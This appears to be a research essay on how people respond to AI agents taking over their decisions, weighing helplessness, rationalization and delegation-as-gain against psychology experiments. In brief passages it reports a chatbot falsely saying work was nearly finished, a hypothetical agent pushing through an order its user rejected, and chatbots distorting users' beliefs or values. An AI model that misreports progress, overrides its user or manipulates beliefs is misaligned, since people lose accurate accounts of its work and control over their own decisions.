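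The other limit is that control does not remove every effect of stress. Stress hormones, for example, rose just as much in rats that could end the shocks as in those that could not.

### How long it lasts

Dogs were helpless 24 hours after a single session of inescapable shocks, but dogs first tested after 48 hours or more were normal. Baratta and colleagues put the usual duration of helplessness at two to three days. This is a problem for the original theory, because if the dogs had learned that nothing they did mattered, it is strange that they forgot it so quickly.

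The reversed theory makes the dogs' recovery easier to explain. Inescapable shocks temporarily weaken a mechanism that normally limits serotonin release, and the mechanism recovers within a few days. On this view, the dogs got better because their brains returned to normal, not because they forgot something they had learned.

The two-to-three-day figure does not always hold. Maier and Seligman's 1976 review reports that dogs that had been through several sessions still failed to escape a week later, and that dogs raised in laboratory cages, with little experience of controlling anything, became helpless for longer after only small amounts of shock. Rats failed at every delay up to a week. *Encore*, a review of animal models of depression, reports that helplessness lasts up to a week in rats and two to three days in mice.

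Susceptibility also varies. *Sex-Specific Brain Transcriptional Signatures in Human MDD* cites work in which only 22% of mice became helpless, a far smaller share than among the dogs. I therefore expect one bad week with an automated system to have little lasting effect on most people. Months of repeated failure could affect them differently, but the animal experiments did not run that long.

### When control comes back

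Wang and Delgado (2021), in *The Protective Effects of Perceived Control During Repeated Exposure to Aversive Stimuli*, tested whether people recover when control returns. Their 22 participants saw a coloured shape before each unpleasant tone and chose between two buttons. "Give up" guaranteed two seconds of the tone. They were told that pressing "Avoid" at the right moment would prevent the tone, but if it didn't, the tone lasted four seconds.

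At first the "avoid" button never worked. Participants pressed it on about 12 of the first 16 trials with the unpleasant tone, and on about 9 of the next 16, which used a new shape. Then, without announcement, the experimenters introduced another shape and let the button work about half the time. Presses rose to an average of 14.6 out of 16 trials.

Pressing "avoid" in that last phase did not save people any noise on average, because a 50% chance of four seconds comes to two seconds, the same as giving up. Participants may have hoped to find the right moment and do better, or they may have preferred a chance of control for its own sake. They quickly started trying again once they saw some sign that their actions worked. Even at their most passive, they still pressed a useless button more than half the time, although giving up would have halved the noise. This looks more like resignation than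 helplessness in the strict sense.

Because the experiment had no comparison group and every participant went through the phases in the same order, it cannot show whether the earlier failures had a lasting effect. Hew and Bramley included a comparison in *Causal inference and learned helplessness*. Their 93 participants moved two sliders to steer a third variable into a target zone. They lost one point for each move and earned five for each step the variable spent in the zone. Some trained on a system that responded erratically and others on a more predictable one, and then everyone used the predictable one.

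People who had trained with little control made about 4.6 fewer moves afterwards, though they now had as much control as anyone else. Those who also had a narrow target zone scored no better than if they had done nothing. So people may recover only partly when they regain control. The difference between the two studies may also come from the feedback, since a tone that fails to sound is an obvious sign of success, while a drifting slider is hard to read.

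Researchers have also tested something like immunization in people. Fielder, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Sense of control buffers against stress*, had some participants play a game that gave them a strong sense of control while others watched relaxing videos. When both groups then faced another task, stress rose about 8 points less among those who had played the game. The result is encouraging, but the study measured how stressed people felt, not how long they kept trying.

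### Does the model fit automated decisions?

In the experiments above, the people and animals that became passive had either faced something unpleasant or struggled with a task. Convenient delegation, such as having the agent file Ruth's newsletters, involves neither. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (2025) describes algorithmic decisions as an exchange in which people give up control to get better outcomes. Under the current explanation, passivity requires prolonged bad events, so there is no reason to expect it from a service that works.

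In the original theory, animals become passive because outcomes do not depend on their actions, so good outcomes that arrive regardless might have the same effect. Maier and Seligman discuss an experiment in which pigeons that had received free food were slower to learn to peck a key for it. Critics replied that the birds had probably learned to stand beside the food hopper. A follow-up experiment answered some of the objections and found the same pattern, but the evidence for this kind of helplessness remained limited.

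Frequent good results may even prevent helpless behaviour. Hew and Bramley cite a 2014 study by Teodorescu and Erev in which frequent rewards did this better than actual control. In Hew and Bramley's own experiment, the size of the target zone did not affect how often people acted, but people with a larger zone felt more in control. Ruth may likewise overestimate her influence over an agent that usually does what she wants, which is a different problem from helplessness.

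The model fits much better when the agent ignores Ruth. If she rejects an order and it goes through anyway, she gets an outcome she dislikes and her rejection has made no difference. The model may fit better still when someone applies for a benefit every month and an automated system refuses it each time, with no reason given and no way to reach a person. That is a serious loss that they cannot prevent. Even then, they can usually complain to a newspaper or ask a friend for help, whereas the dog in the hammock had no alternative.

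Whether their passivity spreads probably depends on how they explain the failure. According to *Learned helplessness and learned controllability* (Tafet and Ortiz Alonso, 2025), people may blame themselves or their circumstances, see the cause as lasting or temporary, and think it affects everything or only one area. If Ruth concludes that the software ignores everyone, she may stop overriding it but still contest the holiday rota. If she concludes that nobody at work listens to her, she may stop doing both.

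The effort required may matter too. In early experiments, rats showed little helplessness when escape took one lever press, but clear helplessness when it took three. By analogy, a discouraged person might still click an override button but not finish a long appeal form.

If people have to detect control before it protects them, those who rarely exercise control may not learn that they have it. This is an inference from the reversal, not a finding. Suppose Ruth has let the agent approve orders for two years without using the override. When it starts making bad purchases, she has no evidence that the override works and may assume that it doesn't.

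The animal evidence supports only part of this. Animals that had never been shocked escaped well, so lack of practice alone does not produce passivity. But the cage-raised dogs, which had little experience of control, became helpless easily. Baratta and colleagues also suggest that people who have had only good experiences may be unable to build immunity, because rats needed both adversity and control to develop it. Years of delegating for convenience might therefore do no visible harm but leave people quicker to give up when something goes wrong.

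However, the students with the panic button did well without ever pressing it, so Ruth might not need practice if she is confident that the override works. But the students' button gave them no control, so her confidence could help her just as much if the override is fake.

No sound study from 2025 or 2026 seems to measure learned helplessness under automated systems, though one may exist under another name. UXmatters' *Learned Helplessness in AI-Assisted Work* (2026) applies the idea to people who stop trying to shape the tools they use, but it is a trade essay, not an experiment. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) reports surveys of more than 3,200 people in the US and the UK, in which benefit recipients were more sceptical of AI in welfare decisions than other people were. That scepticism doesn't show whether they had given up, because a sceptical claimant might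 appeal every decision or none. The trials by Liu and colleagues did measure persistence, and people gave up on more problems after losing an AI assistant. But those people had been getting help, not failing to influence an outcome they disliked.

A good study could copy the triadic design. One group of workers would have an override that reversed the agent's bad decisions. Each person in a second group would see the same decisions reversed at the same moments as a partner in the first group, whatever they clicked. A third group would work without the agent. All three groups would then use an unrelated system in which complaints do work, with some workers tested a day later and others after a month. Passivity in the second group would be much more worrying if it spread to the unrelated system and lasted than if it appeared only on the first day or only with the original agent.

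## The case for acceptance: approving of what cannot be changed

Suppose the help desk never answers Ruth, and head office confirms that the agent is staying. She could keep fighting or give up. She could also rationalize the handover by starting to think that the $400 order was fine after all, and that checking invoices was always the dullest part of her week.

Ruth then no longer dislikes the result, so she is neither fighting nor giving up. If the company held a secret ballot on keeping the agent, she would vote to keep it, whereas she would vote against it if she were only resigned. Her manager could truthfully report that she supports the change. This makes rationalization the hardest response for an outsider to object to, because she has no grievance left, even a private one.

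### Where the idea comes from

Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance holds that people feel uncomfortable when their beliefs conflict with each other or with something they have done, and that they reduce the discomfort by changing whatever is easiest to change. People can't undo a past action, so they often change the belief instead. *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (Kay, Jimenez and Jost, 2002) lists several supporting findings, including that people invent new reasons for choices that turned out badly, and that after choosing between two options they rate the chosen one higher than before and the rejected one lower.

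A recent replication of one of the theory's standard experiments did not find the predicted effect. In the experiment, students write an essay in favour of something they oppose, such as higher tuition fees, and some of them feel free to refuse. The theory predicts that these students will change their opinions more, because they can't tell themselves they were made to write it. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (2024) tested this with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries and found no significant difference between students who had a choice and those who did not. The result weakens the best-known evidence for the theory, but Sleegers et al. (2024), in *When replication fails*, agree with their critics that it doesn't disprove the theory, since their replication tested only one way of producing dissonance.

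The theory is also too narrow for Ruth's case. Dissonance researchers have mostly studied people who justify their own actions, but head office imposed the agent on Ruth.

The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster broadened the idea in his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*, named after Aesop's fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they were not ripe. Elster argued that people often adjust their preferences to what is available without noticing, and he distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might. He thought this unnoticed adjustment was a problem for anyone who judges a society by how well it satisfies people's preferences. By the same reasoning, if Ruth reports in a staff survey that she is satisfied, that is weak evidence that the handover was good for her.

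According to system justification theory, which John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji proposed in 1994, people are motivated to see the social, economic and political arrangements they live under as fair and legitimate. They do this to some degree even if they had no part in making the arrangements and are worse off because of them.

In 1982, Fred Rothbaum, John Weisz and Samuel Snyder took a more generous view of adjustment. They distinguished primary control, in which people change the world to suit themselves, from secondary control, in which people change themselves to suit the world. Partly to challenge the research on learned helplessness, they suggested that people who look passive may be seeking secondary control, for instance by predicting events well enough to avoid disappointment, identifying with someone powerful, or finding meaning in what happened. Ruth might learn the agent's habits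 so well that it never surprises her, or take some pride in working for a company with such a clever system. But almost any calm reaction, including plain resignation, could count as secondary control unless the researcher also finds out whether the person feels better off for it.

Several of these theories imply that people will like an outcome more as it becomes more likely, even if they didn't want it. Kay and colleagues tested this before the 2000 US presidential election by giving 288 Democrats, Republicans and nonpartisans different information about who was likely to win and asking how desirable each result would be. In a second study, 203 students considered a large or small rise or fall in tuition fees that was more or less likely. When people had a real stake in the outcome, they rated both welcome and unwelcome outcomes as more desirable the more likely they seemed.

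Reactance theory predicts nearly the opposite for something people want. Having a stake in the outcome also matters. Earlier researchers had found no rationalization when they asked students about events such as higher ticket prices for major sports, and Kay and colleagues suspected that the students didn't care enough.

### Certain and uncertain restrictions

Laurin and colleagues noticed that researchers who kept finding rationalization had studied a different kind of loss from those who kept finding reactance. People in dissonance experiments had usually done something they could not take back, while the students in Brehm's record experiment could have bought the missing record. Laurin and colleagues therefore proposed that people rationalize a restriction that seems absolute, meaning complete, certain and permanent, and react against one that does not. Camille Wortman and Brehm had already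 argued in 1975 that expected control matters, but they used it to explain when people fight back and when they become helpless, not when they come to approve of the restriction.

In the first study, 76 undergraduates read online that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. All except a control group also read that their government had decided to lower the limits. Some of them read that the change would definitely happen, and the rest that it would happen if a majority of officials voted for it, which was likely. Laurin and colleagues combined the students' ratings of support and annoyance into one score.

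The table gives standardized regression coefficients. A positive number means students viewed lower limits more favourably than the control group did, and a negative number means less favourably. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the manipulation had no effect. Psychologists conventionally want it below .05.

| | Limits certain | Limits awaiting a vote |
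|---|---|---|
| All students | +0.26 (p = .04) | −0.18 (p = .06) |
| Frequent drivers | +0.41 (p = .02) | −0.40 (p = .02) |
| Infrequent drivers | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Only students who drove often, and so would be affected by the restriction, showed either effect. This fits the finding that people rationalize what matters to them.

But the students could have reached these conclusions without any wish to feel better. A law that is certain to pass may look good because nobody seems to oppose it, while a law that still faces a vote may look doubtful.

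Laurin and colleagues designed the second study to rule this out. They recruited 258 US residents, who read about the dangers of using a phone while driving. Some also read about a government plan to ban this, which was certain, very likely or somewhat likely to take effect. The text was about the United States for half the participants and India for the other half. If people merely inferred from the plan's certainty that it was sensible, they should have done so for either country.

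People who read about a definite ban on using a phone while driving in the United States valued doing so less than those who read about the same ban in India. When the ban was uncertain, those who read about the American one valued phone use more. Without a ban, the country made no difference. People apparently adjusted their opinions only when the rule would apply to them.

The very likely ban provoked about as much reactance as the somewhat likely one. Laurin and colleagues conclude that even a slim chance of escape makes people push back. Laurin explains in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Situations They're Stuck With* that fighting a rule is pointless if it can't be changed, but if there is some chance of beating it, wanting the forbidden thing more gives a person the energy to try.

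### How much the 2012 experiments can bear

Two experiments are limited evidence for such a neat result. The first had about 25 students per group, and its reactance effect across all students just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The effect was clearer among students who drove more than average, but that estimate comes from the same small sample. The second study had about 32 people in each of its eight groups, too few to rule out that a slim chance and a fair chance have somewhat different effects.

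Participants also only read about the rules, without having to drive more slowly or put down a phone, and they answered within minutes. The experiments therefore can't show whether their approval would last through a month of slower journeys.

The experiments were also narrower than the theory, because they varied only how certain the restriction was, not how complete or permanent it was. If an agent will definitely approve small orders but might never approve large ones, the restriction is certain but incomplete. The theory counts this restriction as nonabsolute, which suggests people would respond with reactance, but neither experiment tested one like it.

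Laurin and colleagues doubt that people would rationalize a very sudden or abhorrent restriction, even if it were certain, such as the American government announcing that it would arrange all marriages from now on. They also expect people's beliefs about whether a rule is permanent to matter more than whether it actually is. Ruth may rationalize an arrangement that head office would willingly reverse, because nobody told her it would.

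No direct replication of the two experiments seems to exist. The nearest independent test is *Turning Restriction Into Change*, which compared a voluntary version of an environmental initiative with two mandatory versions, one absolute and one relative. Its participants, about 110 in all, reported slightly more reactance to the mandatory versions (averages of 2.28 and 2.51, against 2.13 for the voluntary one), but neither difference was significant. This is weak evidence against the original findings, because the sample was small and the analysis concerned reactance, not approval. Still, the reactance half of the pattern did not appear clearly in this similar test.

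In a later paper, *Response to restrictive policies* (Laurin, Kay and colleagues, 2013), participants endorsed restrictive policies and played down the freedom they were losing when nothing drew their attention to the restriction, or when something did but their minds were busy with another task. They pushed back only when the experimenters had them concentrate fully on what the policy restricted.

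If this is right, acceptance is closer to the default, and reactance takes some effort. That would matter a lot for software, which people mostly use while thinking about something else. When Ruth dismisses a notice that says "we have updated how approvals work" on her way to a meeting, her situation is close to the conditions that produced approval. But the 2012 experiments don't fit this account perfectly, because people who read about an uncertain rule pushed back without any special prompt to dwell on the restriction. Reading a short text about a ban may have been enough to make them dwell on it.

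### What happens when the change arrives

Laurin (2018) next asked whether people rationalize a change more once it takes effect. *Inaugurating Rationalization* reports three field studies of real events, which answer the complaint that the rules in earlier studies existed only on a screen.

San Francisco began restricting the sale of plastic water bottles in 2014. According to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*, Laurin surveyed 29 residents the day before the ban took effect and 50 in the following week. The second group liked the ban more. Laurin recruited different people for each survey through Facebook advertisements, so the groups may have differed from the start. She treated this study as preliminary.

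The second study followed 248 smokers in Ontario, which banned smoking in parks and on restaurant and bar patios in 2015. All first reported how much of their smoking they did in various places. Laurin then asked 127 of them again two days before the law took effect, and the other 121 two days after. Those asked before the law gave much the same answers as they had the first time. Those asked afterwards recalled smoking less in the places where it was now illegal.

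Laurin thinks the smokers adjusted their memories so that the law would seem to take less away from them. They may also have been reluctant to admit to a habit that had just become an offence, which would change their answers but not their memories. Similarly, after the handover, Ruth might remember having approved only a few orders a week.

In the third and strongest study, Laurin surveyed 621 Americans three times about Donald Trump's first presidency, in early December 2016, in mid-January 2017, and during the three days after the inauguration. She registered the design and analysis in advance. After the inauguration, participants were nearly twice as likely to have become more positive as more negative. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* reports the same pattern among people who had preferred another candidate and people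 who thought Trump performed badly on inauguration day. The presidency also felt more real to participants once it had begun, and this seemed to account for their change in attitude.

Since the same people answered each time, differences between groups can't explain the result. But the study had no comparison group that went through the same weeks without an inauguration, and Kay and colleagues had criticized earlier election studies because news coverage and the winner's behaviour also change in the interval. Laurin checked for this by asking participants whether they had learned anything new about Trump, and the shift also appeared among those who said they had not. This makes new information a less likely explanation, although people are not always aware of what has influenced them.

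The ratio also shows only the direction in which people's views moved. Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing* describes the critics' views as at least slightly more positive, but people whose views improve slightly can still oppose the change. Laurin herself notes that people often intensely dislike the status quo. Rationalization may therefore reduce opposition to a change without producing what most people would call approval.

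Armin Granulo and colleagues found a similar drop on a larger scale, according to the British Psychological Society's *Unpopular policies get an easier ride once passed* (2025). They analysed almost 50,000 survey responses from 2005 and 2006 on smoking bans in European workplaces. Opposition was stronger where a ban was due in the coming year, and it fell considerably in countries that introduced one. In an experiment, 719 people imagined a 30% tax increase on cars, alcohol or meat. They were angrier if the increase was still to come than if it was already in force.

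Another 600 people imagined a ban on commuting by car. Those who thought the ban was still to come felt they were losing more, while those who thought it was in force paid more attention to its benefits for society. This suggests a simpler mechanism than self-deception, in which people focus on their losses before a change and on its purpose afterwards.

The team describes its finding as fading reactance, which is not the same as greater approval. The difference matters in Ruth's case because people who have resigned themselves may also be less angry. The greater attention to social benefits is better evidence of a changed evaluation than the drop in anger is. Most workplace handovers also lack an obvious public benefit like cleaner air, so an employee who looks past her own loss might find only that the company saves money.

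### Do people need a motive to defend the system?

Critics of system justification accept that people often support arrangements that disadvantage them, but doubt that a special motive explains this support. Chuma Owuamalam, Mark Rubin and Russell Spears argue that it can come from ordinary group interests, for instance when people hope their group will rise within the system. In 2013 Mark Brandt tested the stronger claim that disadvantaged people defend the system even more than advantaged people do, and found no consistent support for it in surveys of more than 150,000 people.

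Jost replied in 2019 that the theory does not require disadvantaged people to be the system's keenest defenders. He argued that the motive to justify the system competes with people's interests as individuals and as members of groups, and that it grows stronger in some situations, such as when people depend on a system or can't leave it. In an experiment that Laurin, Steven Shepherd and Kay published in 2010, participants defended their country's arrangements more after reading that it would be hard to emigrate, which supports the point about leaving.

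The critics seem right that the broad claim about disadvantaged groups has not held up well. Jost saves the theory partly by making it less definite, since most survey results are compatible with a motive that is sometimes weaker than others. But the narrower idea that people think better of what they can't escape depends less on this dispute, because experimenters can test it by varying how escapable something seems.

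The dispute does change what we should expect Ruth to do next. If she supports the agent because she hopes to be promoted to run it, she should turn against it when somebody else gets the job. If she supports it because she feels stuck with it, learning that she isn't stuck should turn her against it.

### When people present AI as inevitable

If this account is right, Ruth should think better of an agent that head office calls permanent than of the same agent in a pilot with a review in June. Views should change most among the staff who used to make the most approval decisions, because they have the most to come to terms with, and hardly at all for her new colleague, who never approved anything. Opinions of the agent should also improve in the days after it goes live, before anyone has much experience of how well it works, and worsen if a neighbouring department gets its approval decisions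 back.

Companies and politicians already describe AI this way. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, where industry witnesses often suggested that AI development was unavoidable. William Dally of the chipmaker NVIDIA said that the "genie is already out of the bottle". Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was considering how to regulate AI, said he didn't think a pause was going to happen. This is weak evidence of rationalization, because Blumenthal's remark shows that he thought a pause was unrealistic, not that he had come to dislike the idea. It fits resignation at least as well.

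People who say that AI will transform the world differ in how much room they leave for doubt. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) contrasts the investor Marc Andreessen, who expects free markets and technology to bring prosperity, with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of disaster but sees a narrow chance to prevent it through international cooperation. If a slim chance is enough to provoke reactance, the institute's message should make people want to resist, while a message without that chance should not. This is an inference from the speed-limit and phone experiments, which involved much smaller stakes.

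Students who use AI for their coursework give reasons that sound like textbook rationalization. In *It's OK Because* (2026), some justified it as normal and practically unavoidable. Many said that it saved time, and they often added that the assignment was busywork, which resembles sour grapes. However, these students chose to hand over the writing, and some were excusing conduct that they knew could get them punished. Cushman's *Rationalization is rational* (2019) uses "rationalization" for cases like this, in which a person acts first and then makes up the beliefs and desires that would have made the action sensible. There is also no baseline to compare the students' reasons with, and some of the assignments may really have been busywork.

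The best evidence on public opinion points the other way. A two-wave Swiss survey, *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), found that people became less accepting of AI after generative tools such as ChatGPT spread. On a simple reading of the theory, acceptance should have risen as AI became a fact of life. A defender could say that the boom drew attention to what AI might take away, the situation in which Laurin and colleagues found reactance in 2013, or that the Swiss did not regard AI in any particular decision as settled. Both explanations are possible, but the theory would be hard to refute if its defenders could always argue that a change was not yet absolute enough.

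An experiment could settle more than a survey can, but none from 2025 or 2026 seems to vary whether people believe AI is inevitable. The closest, by Menon and Zhang, is described in UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* and varied how soon people expected automation to arrive. Participants were not especially worried even when they read that it could happen soon. But people can expect automation within a few years and still think it can be stopped, and on Laurin's account their belief about whether it can be stopped should determine whether they push back or approve.

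## The case that no loss is felt: delegation as a gain

Ruth had something to rationalize because head office forced the agent on her. In the version where she signed up for it herself, she gave the agent three chores and got part of her week back, so she may have nothing to rationalize.

The three accounts so far all begin with the person noticing something bad, whether a threatened freedom, unpleasant events they can't stop or an unwelcome fact. The fourth view is that a convenient handover often involves none of these. People compare what they can do with the system to what they could do without it, and see a gain. If so, their silence needs no special explanation.

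The view describes only what people feel, and their feelings could mislead them. Ruth might feel more capable than ever while getting worse at spotting a bad invoice. She wouldn't object, because she feels no loss, but her manager might still have reason to worry about the skill she has lost.

The view makes predictions that an observer could check. It predicts that Ruth will say the agent adds to what she can do, keep using it after it makes mistakes, and ignore a switch that would return approvals to her. It also predicts that she would be annoyed if the company withdrew the agent. Reactance theory makes this last prediction too, because using the agent has become one of the freedoms she believes she has. A contented delegator may therefore fight quite hard to keep the agent, but not to regain the approvals she gave away.

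### People who feel more capable

The closest study of how this feels is *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The team, mostly from Google's Jigsaw unit and the consultancy Gemic, studied 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore who used an AI chatbot every day, in most cases ChatGPT. In spring 2025 the main participants recorded short videos about three experiences with AI. Researchers then interviewed people for about two hours each in their homes and offices.

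Participants most often reported a stronger sense of agency, which the researchers define as the ability to take meaningful action to shape the world around oneself. A Singaporean woman, called Charmaine in the study, said AI had improved her writing and speaking at work, and credited it with higher pay and more respect from male colleagues. A German flight attendant used it to learn enough to become a DJ. A parent used it to learn enough about autism services to judge the specialists offering to help. Gains like the parent's, in dealing with institutions, were less common than gains in finishing tasks, thinking clearly, managing emotions or handling relationships.

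Serious mistakes did not put these people off. Rhonda, a business owner, asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It told her several times that the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it, and credited AI with helping her recognize spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult, which mattered far more to her than the presentation. A medical student who received a made-up figure in investment advice was equally relaxed, saying, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place."

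Beacock and colleagues conclude that people judged the chatbot mainly by whether using it made them more capable, rather than by its reliability, and put up with errors as long as they thought it did.

This complicates the prediction that Ruth will push back when she finds that a $400 order has gone through without her. If the agent has given her enough in other ways, she might not mind. But Rhonda's chatbot failed to do something she wanted, whereas Ruth's agent would have done something she was trying to stop, and being overruled may be harder to forgive than a mistake.

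Many of the same people were worried. Travis, who used AI to improve his data analysis, caught himself wanting to ask a chatbot to do a simple sum and feared he was "getting dumb". Valerie enjoyed the longer lunches that AI made possible but didn't want to become too reliant on it. Elsa, a German actor and support worker, felt powerless to stop its effect on society. Most participants were very sceptical about that effect but did not plan to change how they used AI.

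Elsa's remark sounds like resignation, although her own use of AI was voluntary. A person can apparently be content to delegate to AI in her own life and resigned about what it does to everyone else. An employee survey with only the question "Are you happy with the agent?" would miss that resignation.

People with unpredictable lives and little support reported the largest gains. Angela, who was juggling several jobs after losing a parent, relied on a chatbot as nutritionist, adviser and "big sister", and credited it with reversing her prediabetes. A teacher with a good network of friends used AI for paperwork and saw it as a tool. Isaac, a young man in the semiconductor industry, felt no gain in agency because he already felt in charge of his life. People who doubted themselves were sometimes worse off. Lila kept revising emails with ChatGPT, then berated herself for the wasted time, and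 believed that anything it wrote was better than what she could write.

If this pattern holds more widely, people with the least control elsewhere may feel they gain the most from delegating. They would then have the least reason to object, though they might also lose the most if the service got worse.

The study can't show how common any of this is, because the researchers deliberately recruited heavy users, and anyone who felt that AI was taking over would probably have stopped using it. The participants explained their own successes, and nobody tested whether Charmaine would have got the pay rise anyway. Participants mainly used chatbots that answer questions rather than agents that act. The lead authors work at Google, which sells a competing chatbot, and Google paid for the research. They do warn that some of the gains may be illusory or may leave people less able later.

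### Approval now and regret later

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harm that users might not notice. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025.

They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not match their values. Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince them that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into ranking jobs above wildlife against their own values, or draft a public comment that doesn't express their position.

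Disempowerment in this sense differs from the loss of control that earlier sections discussed. Ruth could forget how to check invoices, or let the agent decide every order, without being disempowered, provided the agent bought what she would have wanted. The definition also counts as disempowering some things that reactance theory ignores, such as a false belief she is happy to hold.

A person's deeper values are rarely clear from a transcript, so Sharma and colleagues mostly rated the *potential* for disempowerment as none, mild, moderate or severe. For actions, the potential is mild if a user asks whether to send a message now, and severe if the user hands over many decisions in several areas of life. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations and another rated the rest.

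Few conversations had severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality, value judgements or actions. The first kind was the most common, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two each appeared in more than one in 10,000. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would mean about 76,000 such conversations daily.

About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% on software development. Ruth's purchase orders are probably more like software development than relationships, so most of the risk this study measured lies outside the kind of work she has handed over.

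Users typically started these exchanges themselves. When they handed over personal decisions, they asked what to say or do and accepted the answer, and relatively few pushed back. They also seemed to like the result. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 Claude interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs up than average, for all three kinds.

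Ratings were far below average when a transcript showed that users had actually acted against their own values or adopted judgements that weren't theirs, and these transcripts often included regret. In the December conversations, for example, some users said they had sent partners or relatives messages drafted by Claude and immediately regretted it. One phrase the researchers highlight is "it wasn't me". But ratings were above average when users had taken on false beliefs, and most of these users in the December conversations still held them.

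So people sometimes approve of a loss because they have not recognized it, and object once they do. Such regret appeared rarely, with distorted actions in only 0.018% of conversations in the December data. The true rate is probably higher, because someone who regrets a message has little reason to go back and tell the chatbot.

In the feedback data, the share of interactions with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The increase roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but Sharma and colleagues could not identify the cause. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving feedback. As models make fewer basic errors, people also have fewer of them to complain about, which would leave other kinds of conversation overrepresented. They also found increases within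 the riskiest subjects, so a change in what people talked about can't explain all of the rise.

The approval ratings are also ambiguous. They apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that left the decision to them. Someone who gives a thumbs up after a chatbot calls her boyfriend toxic may have liked the sympathy rather than the chance to let the chatbot decide. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the ratings could reflect either a weakness of short-term feedback or a robust human desire to defer, but they can't determine which from their data.

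Anthropic's role calls for some caution because it makes Claude, it employed the lead author, and its models rated conversations with Claude. The ratings were within one level of a human rater's more than 95% of the time, but that is a fairly loose test on a four-level scale. However, the findings are hardly flattering to the company, and the team published its rating instructions so that others can apply them to other chatbots.

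### Accepting a wrong answer

Neither of these studies could compare people with and without AI on the same task. Shaw and Nave (2026) made that comparison in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, using three experiments with 1,372 participants, including a small online sample that repeated the first experiment. They studied what they call cognitive surrender, adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish this from handing a specific task to a tool while continuing to think, as people do with a calculator.

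Participants answered seven questions, each designed to have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants could choose to consult a chatbot beside the questions. Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a confident explanation either way.

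The first experiment took place in a laboratory with 359 people, of whom 121 had no chatbot.

| | Answered correctly | Consulted the chatbot | Followed its answer, if they consulted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% | – | – |
| Chatbot set to be right | 71.0% | 54.4% | 92.7% |
| Chatbot set to be wrong | 31.5% | 52.8% | 79.8% |

Accounts of this research give different figures for how often people followed wrong answers. The paper reports 79.8% for the first experiment and 73.2% across all the experiments, counting only the questions on which people consulted the chatbot. They consulted it on about half the questions, so in the first experiment they followed a wrong answer on roughly 42% of the questions where the chatbot was set to give one.

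Even that overstates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answers were ones that people find tempting anyway, and participants without it got more than half the questions wrong, so some of those who followed it would have made the same mistake alone. The fall in correct answers, from 45.8% to 31.5%, is a better measure. It is substantial, but much smaller than "four in five" suggests.

Access to the chatbot also helped on average. Although it was wrong about half the time, participants who had it answered roughly 51% of the questions correctly, about five percentage points more than those without it. If people had behaved the same way regardless of its accuracy, access would have helped as long as the chatbot was right more than about 36% of the time. On this evidence, someone who sees delegation as a gain may well be correct, even when the system is often wrong.

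Access to the chatbot raised participants' confidence by more than their results justified. Those who had it rated their confidence at 77.0% on average, against 65.3% for those without it, and confidence did not fall significantly among people who had received more wrong answers. This is probably the clearest experimental support for the view that no loss is felt, because the people whose answers got worse did not sense that anything had gone wrong.

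In the second experiment, a 30-second limit made people less accurate but barely changed how often they followed wrong answers. In the third, Shaw and Nave told one group straight away whether each answer was right, and gave them 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for every correct one.

Participants who received payment and feedback rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the group without them. Their accuracy on those questions was also higher, at 45.5% compared with 30.7%. But the difference was even larger when people answered without the chatbot, at 64.2% compared with 42.4%. Payment and feedback made people try harder, but wrong answers still lowered their accuracy, relative to what they could do alone, at least as much as in the other group.

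Because the payment and feedback came together, the experiment can't show which one mattered. The difference is important for Ruth because her company could easily reward her for catching bad orders, but it could not tell her within seconds whether an order was bad. It might not discover a faulty delivery for months.

"Surrender" is also a strong word for what Shaw and Nave observed. They classified people by their answers, so someone who thought hard and still agreed with the chatbot counts as having surrendered. They acknowledge that deferring to a better system can be sensible. The tasks were also short puzzles with little at stake, so accepting an answer did not mean giving up a decision people cared about.

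### Decisions that people want to keep

People sometimes pay to keep decisions, so they must sometimes mind giving them up. In 2014 the economists Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz published a method for measuring how much people value the right to decide for its own sake, apart from what it earns them. A large majority of their participants valued the right beyond its practical benefit.

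In 2017 Sebastian Bobadilla-Suarez, Cass Sunstein and Tali Sharot found that people gave up money to control their own payoff more often than they should have if they wanted to earn the most. Overconfidence did not explain this, and the participants seemed to know that their choices were costing them money. These findings rule out the strongest form of the fourth view, that deciding is only a burden people are glad to avoid.

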